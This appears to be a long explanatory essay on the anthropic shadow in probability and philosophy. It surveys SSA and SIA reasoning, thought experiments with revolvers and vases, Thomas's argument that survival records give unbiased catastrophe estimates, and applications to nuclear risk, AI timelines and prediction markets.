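Two commenters discussed the same question in 2024 in a conversation about a paper by Thomas. Lukas Finnveden considered two planets whose chance of catastrophe after the first period was either 50% or 10%, with each value equally likely at the start. A survivor in the second period would give the higher risk a probability of 0.385 under SSA and 0.357 under SIA. trammell attributed the difference between the two results to the doomsday argument, and Finnveden found this explanation persuasive. Finnveden had also noted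 that the difference disappears if each planet's risk is determined separately, so that every universe contains both dangerous and safe planets.

That leaves the narrow reference class, which is hard to defend. Taylor called it an odd choice because a class that depends on when you live removes the doomsday argument, which is supposed to follow from SSA. It would also lead to strange conclusions later. If the class is everyone born after the first cold war, it includes people living before and after a second one, so surviving the second would count as evidence although surviving the first did not. To avoid this, you would have to redraw the class after every danger. The commenter who proposed the model agreed that it was very strange and did not believe in the anthropic shadow either.

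Someone else in the thread suggested a more natural-sounding reference class: people who think about anthropic reasoning. Most of them started in the 1990s or later, and a nuclear war would have hit university towns. This class is close to the post-war class without being defined by the war, but it is hard to see why an interest in anthropic reasoning should determine what counts as evidence about missiles. Toby Crisford, who had written an earlier post against the shadow, said in a comment on Thomas's paper that many worlds could technically rescue the shadow, but only with a strange reference class that is hard to define.

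The calculation under *No Anthropic Evidence* that put the chance of a loaded gun at four-fifths relies on the same two assumptions. There, branches of the player replace Earths, the hidden coin is the shared risk, and the reference class is the surviving copies. Weighting by the number of survivors, as SIA does, returns the chance to one half.

*Learning Russian Roulette*, an earlier LessWrong post, shows why somebody might want the anthropic shadow to be true. In its example, you remember playing Russian roulette many times for a dollar a round and always surviving, while about a sixth of the other players died each round. Either everyone faces the same risk, or you alone cannot lose. Each round you survive multiplies the odds in favor of the second hypothesis by 6/5, under both SSA and SIA. After enough rounds you would believe you cannot lose, much as King's survivor comes to believe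 in an anthropic angel, and you would keep playing. The post treats this as a defect in both rules. One commenter found that SSA blocks the update if the world is big enough to contain many copies of you and the dead ones are left out of the reference class, but thought the update was correct and preferred SIA.

Another commenter defended updating toward immunity by counting people. Suppose one person in N is immune to the gun, and K rounds kill all but one in N of the rest. If N² people each attempt 2K rounds, about N immune people and one ordinary person survive. Nearly all the survivors who believe they are immune are right. The ordinary survivor is wrong only because very good evidence can sometimes mislead anyone.

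### A revolver aimed at a vase

*Learning as you play* defends the anthropic shadow without relying on death or any anthropic rule. It argues that the shadow is "trivially true" of any game in which the result that would teach you something also stops you from playing.

Its first game uses a six-chamber revolver loaded with an unknown number of bullets, from one to five. On each turn you spin the cylinder and fire at an antique vase worth V. An empty chamber earns you a reward R, while a bullet destroys the vase and ends the game. You can quit at any time and keep the vase. If there are *n* bullets, firing until the vase breaks earns R(6 − *n*)/*n* on average, so you should fire if this average exceeds V and otherwise quit at once.

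While you are still playing, you can only have seen empty chambers. The post concludes that this sequence teaches you nothing because, given that you are still in the game, it had a probability of one whatever the number of bullets. Its author added in the comments that even if survival does count as evidence, it can only make you more confident when you were already willing to fire, and that if the game was a bad one, you find out when the vase breaks.

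The second argument is correct about this game but does not support the first. As one commenter put it, a change of strategy implies an update, but a player can also update without changing strategy. It would be absurd to be no more confident after a hundred empty chambers.

Another commenter derived the update from expected winnings. Suppose the gun is equally likely to have one bullet or five. You survive the first shot with probability 5/6 if it has one and 1/6 if it has five, so the chance that it has one bullet and you reach the second turn is 5/12, while the chance that it has five and you reach the second turn is 1/12. The one-bullet case should therefore get five times as much weight when you plan your second turn, which is the same as updating from odds of 1:1 to 5:1.

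The update affects what you should do if you did not choose to start. Suppose the vase is worth 4R. Firing until it breaks earns 5R on average with one bullet and 0.2R with five. The average of the two is 2.6R, so you should decline to play. But if somebody forces you to fire once and the chamber is empty, the odds are 5:1 in favor of one bullet, carrying on is worth about 4.2R, and you should keep firing. Someone who refused to update would stop and take the vase. The commenter who raised this possibility observed that forced play fairly describes existential risk, since nobody can decline it.

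Willing players can use the update too, if the terms change as they play. A commenter on *Anthropically blind* had earlier proposed two rounds of Russian roulette with one bullet in an unknown number of chambers, a prize for surviving both rounds and a smaller one for stopping after the first. King said that surviving the first round rules out a one-chamber gun, and the commenter replied, wrongly, that players learn nothing more from it. Suppose the gun is equally likely to have two chambers or six, and the prizes are 100 and 70. After one survival, the odds are 5:3 in favor of six chambers, and the expected value of going on is about 70.8. Without the update it would seem to be only 66.7, and the player would stop. Planning from the beginning gives the same answer as updating, since playing both rounds is worth 47.2 and stopping after one is worth 46.7.

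A commenter on the vase game made the point with a gun to which somebody may secretly add a bullet before each shot, with a 50% chance each time. If the gun starts with one bullet, a player who has fired four times and ignores having survived expects it to contain three. The correct expectation is about 2.4, because a gun that had gained many bullets would probably have gone off. The player therefore overestimates the danger and quits too early.

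### Blanks as near misses

The post's second game introduces near misses. Exactly three chambers are loaded with cartridges from a bag in which an unknown fraction *b* are blanks. An empty chamber pays R, a blank pays nothing but lets you continue, and a real bullet breaks the vase. You want to know *b* because firing until the vase breaks earns R/(1 − *b*) on average.

Suppose you have fired N times and L of the shots were blanks. The post considers only what a player can see while still in the game, which gives a likelihood of

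b^L / (1 + b)^N.

Each turn actually has a probability of ½ of an empty chamber and *b*/2 of a blank. If you keep the probability of surviving in the calculation, the likelihood is

b^L / 2^N.

If every value of *b* is equally likely at the start (a uniform prior), ten turns without a blank lower the average estimate of *b* from 0.5 to about 0.12 under the post's formula. On this account, a shortage of near misses is bad news, since it suggests that most of the cartridges are real and you have been lucky. With the full formula, the estimate stays at 0.5. An empty chamber comes up half the time whatever is in the bag, so ten of them provide no evidence about the cartridges.

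The post's formula can also make a player abandon a sensible plan. The post's simulated players put their average estimate of *b* into R/(1 − *b*) and quit if the vase is worth more than the result. With a vase worth 1.9R they agree to play, because an estimate of 0.5 makes playing worth 2R. If the first chamber is empty, their estimate drops to 0.44, playing seems worth about 1.8R, and they all quit, even though nothing has happened that bears on the blanks.

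Yet among players who last a long time in any one game, the post's formula approaches the true value of *b*, while the full formula approaches certainty that the gun is harmless. Suppose *b* is 0.5 and you are still playing after thirty turns. Typically, about a third of your shots will have been blanks. With ten blanks, the post's formula peaks at exactly 0.5, while the full formula gives an average of 0.92.

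But only about one player in 5,600 lasts thirty turns when *b* is 0.5. If every value of *b* is equally likely, most players who have survived thirty turns with ten blanks are in much safer games, because a game with *b* at 0.9 is about 357 times as likely to produce that record as one with *b* at 0.5. Across all the games the prior allows, the full formula is calibrated, meaning players who use it are right as often as they expect to be. The post's formula works well for the rare survivors of dangerous games but makes the far more numerous survivors of safe games too pessimistic. A player who wants to win as much as possible and doesn't know which game this is should use the full formula.

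This relies heavily on the prior, and a uniform prior may be naive. A commenter noted that in real life the person running the game often knows what the vase is worth and how many bullets are in the gun. A player who suspects this should start with a lower estimate of *b*. The post's advice to look for knowledge from outside the game, about how the gun and cartridges work, is sound under either formula.

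## Estimating catastrophe from a record of survival, 2024 to 2026

King's proof needs an agent who plans ahead and cares about the results. Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, reached much the same conclusion in September 2024 without using policies or utilities. On this account, what you should believe depends on the evidence you have, and the fact that you could hardly have had different evidence doesn't matter in itself.

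Much of the anthropic shadow's appeal comes from a comparison with fishing. If a net has six-inch holes, a catch of long fish is no evidence about small fish in the pond, because they would have slipped through. But Thomas supposes we know that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in this pond. The large holes are then good evidence that there are no small fish, even though the net still couldn't have caught one. In human history, the equivalent of the holes is that people are still here, which might also be evidence.

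### Supervolcanoes and the factor of 5.5

In Thomas's model, a supervolcano erupts before each generation with probability *p*, and humanity survives each eruption with probability *q*. Jack lives in the *n*th generation. He knows *q* and wants to estimate *p*. The geological record shows eruptions before a fraction *f* of the generations so far, all of which humanity survived. Thomas argues that if *n* is large, Jack should be confident that *p* is close to *f*, just as he could be confident of a coin's bias after tossing it many times.

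Ćirković and his co-authors seem to say that *f* will be much too low. Their formula, pq / (1 − p + pq), divides the chance of an eruption that humanity survives by the chance that a generation avoids a fatal one. With *p* = 1/2 and *q* = 1/10, this is 0.05/0.55, so survivors should expect to find eruptions before only 1/11 of past generations, although the true rate is 1/2, or 5.5 times as high.

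This calculation correctly predicts the record when the rate is known, but Jack has to estimate the rate from the record. If there has been one eruption in eleven generations, should he estimate the rate at 1/11, or multiply that by 5.5 and get 1/2?

| | If p = 1/2 | If p = 1/11 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives eleven generations | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for the low rate |
| The record shows one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for the high rate |
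| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for the low rate |

Ćirković and his co-authors noticed the effect in the second row, which does favour the higher rate. But they left out the much stronger effect in the first row. Getting heads once in eleven tosses of an ordinary coin would also favour 1/11 over 1/2 by 72 to 1, so the danger of extinction has made no difference.

The two effects cancel for any record. The probability of a particular history with *k* eruptions, all survived, is

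pᵏ × qᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The factor *qᵏ* is the same for every value of *p*, so it cancels when Jack compares rates, leaving the formula for a coin.

Thomas calls the mistake base-rate neglect. A negative medical test may be strong evidence that a patient is healthy, but if the patient was almost certainly ill before the test, they may still be more likely to be ill than healthy. Similarly, one eruption in eleven generations would suggest a high rate if Jack had no other information, but his survival has already made a high rate very unlikely.

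The same reasoning applies when every eruption is fatal. Jack's record must then contain no eruptions, and Thomas thinks Jack should conclude that *p* is close to zero. The observed frequency, zero, is probably a slight underestimate, but so is the observed frequency of heads for a coin that has landed tails a thousand times.

### A Martian and a blue sky

Jack could not have discovered a fatal eruption in his own past. To test whether this matters, Thomas imagines Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She studies Earth's history and learns everything Jack knows, including that he exists. She could have discovered a fatal eruption, so the anthropic shadow does not affect her estimate, and she should conclude that *p* is close to *f*. The only relevant difference between their evidence is that Jack knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill", and it is hard to see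 how that could be evidence about volcanoes.

Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) had made a similar argument using an imagined catastrophe that kills nobody but may, each time it happens, permanently turn the sky from blue to green. People who still see a blue sky have, on average, had fewer catastrophes than the true rate would predict. But a blue sky is also more likely if the rate is low. The two effects cancel, so these people can ignore the colour of the sky and estimate the rate by counting catastrophes.

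Jonas Moss objected in the comments that people can live under either sky but cannot observe their own extinction, so they must take their existence as given. Crisford replied with an example of two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. If surviving taught you nothing, you should be equally willing to use either gun for a second round. But people who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive about once in 1,000 games, because they always use the dangerous gun once. Moss came to agree that it was incoherent to take survival as given when learning about the gun but not when deciding what to do next. Crisford also asked whether people who evolved on a planet with a quiet history should move to a second planet, given that one of the two has far more catastrophes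 than the other.

Will Howard raised a decision problem in the EA Forum discussion of Thomas's paper. Players repeatedly draw a ball from a jar and die if it is red. After many rounds, the survivors can draw again or accept a fixed 10% chance of death. They have seen only safe balls, so they will all choose to draw, even if their jar is dangerous. Howard thought this made ordinary updating irrational.

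Some invented numbers show why it doesn't. Suppose 500 players have jars with 5% red balls and 500 have jars with 25%. After ten rounds, about 299 of the first group and 28 of the second are alive. If all the survivors draw again, about 22 will die, compared with about 33 if they all take the fixed risk. The 28 would be better off with the fixed risk, but no player can tell which group they are in. Howard simulated the original game, found that ordinary updating gave the best strategy, and withdrew the objection.

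### When belief should match a known chance

Thomas identifies one premise that others may reject: if you know that a coin has a chance *p* of landing heads, you should assign probability *p* to heads. This seems obvious, but less so if the coin affects how many people exist.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, learning which person you are is evidence for a world with fewer people. If a coin toss decides the number of people, your belief about the toss can match the known chance either before or after you learn who you are, but not both. Thomas argues that it should match afterwards, because ordinary reasoning about coins should not depend on how many people a toss will eventually produce.

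Somebody who chooses the other starting point can arrive at the doomsday argument. But as Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the forum discussion, Jack and Jill should still agree under the Self-Sampling Assumption if they use the same reference class and it treats them alike. Rejecting the premise might therefore change both their estimates, but it would not give Jack a special reason to distrust his planet's history.

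Work on life in the universe raises the same issue. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose a rule that multiplies the probability that a person with exactly your memories exists by the probability that you are that person out of everyone in the reference class. They argue that the choice of class doesn't affect substantive conclusions if the class is large enough for the question. They do not estimate catastrophe rates, but their rule can be applied to the many Earths that share one level of nuclear risk. With everyone in the class, it gives odds of about 48 to 1 in favor of low risk, the same as the Self-Sampling Assumption. A class containing only people born after the war seems too small for a question about the war.

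Whether existence can count as evidence is still disputed. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) accepts that nobody could observe a lifeless world, but argues that this does not explain why a world with life exists. Its argument for many histories depends on treating the existence of life as something to explain.

### Two earlier estimates

In 2019, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall estimated the natural extinction rate of *Homo sapiens* from the species' survival for about 200,000 years. With a constant annual rate μ, the chance of surviving that long is e^(−200,000μ). This is 99.8% if the rate is 1 in 100 million and less than one in a million if it is 7 in 100,000, so survival is about a million times more likely at the lower rate.

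They worried that this might be misleading, because a species may need a long time to develop members who can study its history. In the extreme case, where humans needed the full 200,000 years, anyone able to ask the question would find a past at least that long. If you take it as given that humans survived until they could ask, their age provides no evidence about the risk of extinction.

Thomas replies that surviving long enough to ask is evidence. Including it gives the original formula multiplied by the chance that humans would have become observers by now, given that they survived. That chance is the same for every extinction rate, so the odds remain about a million to one. Someone with a strong enough prior for a high rate could still believe the rate is high, so these are not the odds that humans are safe.

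Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the anthropic shadow by using the date of the Earth's formation. Their method gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of about one event such as vacuum decay per 2.5 billion years. Thomas finds that using the 13.7 billion years without such an event here gives a stricter limit of about one per 4.5 billion years, so Tegmark and Bostrom's limit was higher than the full evidence warranted.

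Both corrections assume that the underlying rate affects our existence only through the events that actually happened. That can be true even when catastrophes help observers evolve. Ćirković suggested that the end-Cretaceous impact had to be within a narrow range of sizes for humans to evolve. If so, our existence is evidence about that impact, but once we know which impacts occurred, it is no further evidence about how often they occur.

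### What a harmless near miss tells you

Jack knows how deadly eruptions are, but nobody knows how deadly nuclear crises are, so we have to estimate both their frequency and their lethality from the record.

Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, starts just after the Cuban missile crisis with a 4% annual chance of an equally severe crisis and a 25% chance that such a crisis leads to nuclear war, which together give a 1% annual risk. Dynomight calculates that 62 years without a nuclear war should lower this estimate to 0.637% for someone who was very unsure about the original figure, but only to 0.986% for someone who was confident in it. If these priors are beta distributions, the first carries as much weight as about 109 years of observations and the second as much as about 4,400. Dynomight thinks nobody understands geopolitics well enough to justify the confident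 prior.

Near misses make it possible to separate frequency from lethality. The following numbers are invented. Suppose there have been 13 close calls in 80 years, none of which escalated, and that before seeing any of them you considered every probability of escalation from zero to one equally likely. After 13 harmless endings, the average estimate of that probability is 1/15. The annual risk is therefore

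13/80 × 1/15 ≈ 1.1%.

Someone who refuses to learn from survival keeps the original average of 1/2 and gets about 8%. This person uses the close calls to estimate how often crises happen but ignores how they ended.

The difference grows as researchers discover more close calls in the same 80 years.

| Close calls, all harmless | Annual risk, learning from how they ended | Annual risk, refusing to learn |
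|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| 13 | 1.1% | 8.1% |
| 26 | 1.2% | 16% |

Each new close call raises the estimated rate of dangerous events and lowers their estimated lethality. In this model, the two changes nearly balance, and the annual risk never exceeds 1/80 (1.25%), however many harmless close calls there are. A long list of narrow escapes is therefore much less alarming than it looks, though not reassuring.

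It also means that unrecorded close calls may matter less than one would expect. Governments keep some secret and may not recognise others, but if the missing ones were similar to the known ones, doubling the list would hardly change the estimate. They would matter if they had come much closer to war than the known ones, because the model's assumption that every close call is equally dangerous would then be wrong.

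The choice of prior matters more. Suppose you start with an average lethality of 1/4 and hold it as firmly as if you had already seen 40 crises, 10 of which escalated. The same 13 harmless endings then lower your estimate only to 10/53, which puts the annual risk at about 3.1%. There is no special reason to prefer the uniform prior, and knowledge about command systems or past decisions should replace it.

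Conditions also change. If only the last 30 years resemble the present, and they contain three of the 13 close calls, the estimate becomes 3/30 × 1/5, or 2% a year. Choosing which years to count can therefore change the estimate as much as the anthropic shadow was supposed to. For a new technology, there may be no relevant years, in which case the estimate has to come from theory.

### Survivors of a nuclear war

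Nuclear war is a poor example of the shadow because, as Michael Vassar argued in Taylor's post, it would probably leave survivors. *"We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again" is a fallacy*, a LessWrong post that defends the shadow, mentions estimates that an all-out war today would kill around 70% of people.

Survival is no evidence about the risk in one case, where there are many Earths and the reference class is people living after the danger. That changes if the catastrophe would leave some people alive. Suppose a cold war has either a 99% or a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, and a nuclear war leaves 30% of the population. If the risk is high, only about 3% of the people alive afterwards live in a world that avoided nuclear war. If it is low, about 97% do. Finding yourself in such a world therefore favours low risk by about 30 to 1, whereas the odds would be even if nuclear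 war killed everyone.

The LessWrong post supports the correction claim with a simulation of 100,000 worlds. Each begins with ten people and suffers random disasters that kill from 2% to 100% of its population. In the first version, the average observer's history gives nearly the right frequency for every disaster short of extinction. When severe disasters can do lasting damage, that history contains only about half the true number of the worst survivable disasters. The author suspects that the real effect is stronger, partly because humanity has had so many close calls.

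But each type of disaster has the same probability in every world, so the simulation can only show what observers will find when that probability is fixed. To learn what observers should infer about the probability, the author would have to vary it between worlds and see which values are most common among worlds with a given history. In Thomas's model, this further step removes the bias.

In *Nuclear Fine-Tuning and the Illusion of Teleology*, Reed defends the no-evidence claim by comparing it with an argument about God. Some people infer a designer from the fact that the universe seems finely tuned for life, and others reply that if there are many universes, some will suit life by chance. Reed argues that if this reply works, many worlds also undermine the inference that past risk was low, which people draw from the absence of nuclear catastrophe. But many worlds undermine that inference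 only if we also assume the narrow reference class.

In the discussion of Thomas's paper, Scott Alexander asked a related question: why should we trust Earth's record of catastrophes, when nearly all planets are hostile to life and we don't conclude from Earth that most are pleasant? The commenter trammell replied that a long history is evidence about this planet, both its atmosphere and its supervolcanoes, and that it would be a mistake to extend the conclusion to other planets.

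### Predicting a war from future survival

Other writers have used the anthropic shadow to make predictions about the future. Karlin (2025), in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, suggests that if advanced AI is close and likely to kill everyone, we should expect a smaller disaster to delay it. The main candidates are an AI-linked bioterror attack that makes the technology taboo and a war over Taiwan that cuts off the supply of advanced chips. Karlin thinks a conventional war might delay AI by about five years and a nuclear war by several decades.

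The argument relies on the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption, which treats your present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments, past and future. Karlin adds that worlds that survive will remember or simulate our time, so we are more likely to be in the past of one of them. Without that addition, the assumption supports the opposite conclusion, as in the doomsday argument. Karlin acknowledges that the theory "could just be false". A commenter, avturchin, thought that even if it is true, a five-year delay would be far too short to produce enough additional observers, and suggested that it would take about 1,000 years.

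A puzzle by Miller and Turchin is a clearer test of this kind of prediction. Before going to sleep, you guess the tenth digit of π. While you are asleep, someone tosses seven quantum coins. You wake up only if your guess was right or all seven landed heads. You believe in quantum immortality, so you are certain you will wake up.

Your guess has a 1/10 chance of being right, and the coins have a 1/128 chance of all landing heads. If you wake up, the probability that you guessed correctly is

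0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/128) ≈ 93%.

But if you already know that you will wake up, it seems you should be 93% confident in your guess before you go to sleep, which is absurd. Miller and Turchin compare the digit of π to whether AI is inherently dangerous, which is the same in every branch of reality. They compare the coins to lucky events, such as a war that slows AI down. They consider giving up on the probabilities, accepting the strange prediction about π, or expecting to see lucky events that help you survive. They call this last option a "future anthropic shadow".

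King removes the puzzle by arguing that quantum immortality is an extra and improbable hypothesis rather than a consequence of many worlds. Without quantum immortality, you have about an 11% chance of waking up, and your guess has a 10% chance of being right. The chance that you guessed right rises to 93% only after you wake up, because waking up is evidence you did not have the night before. Nobody has yet observed humanity surviving advanced AI, so its survival cannot be evidence today for a war over Taiwan.

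Future deaths can still distort one kind of forecast, the price in a prediction market. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* points out that people who bet on a deadly event can't collect if it kills them. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening and would kill every trader half the time. Out of every 100 cases, the traders survive in 90, and the event happens in 10 of those. Traders who care only about money they live to spend would therefore pay about 11 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens. The market price would be too low even if they all believed the probability was 20%.
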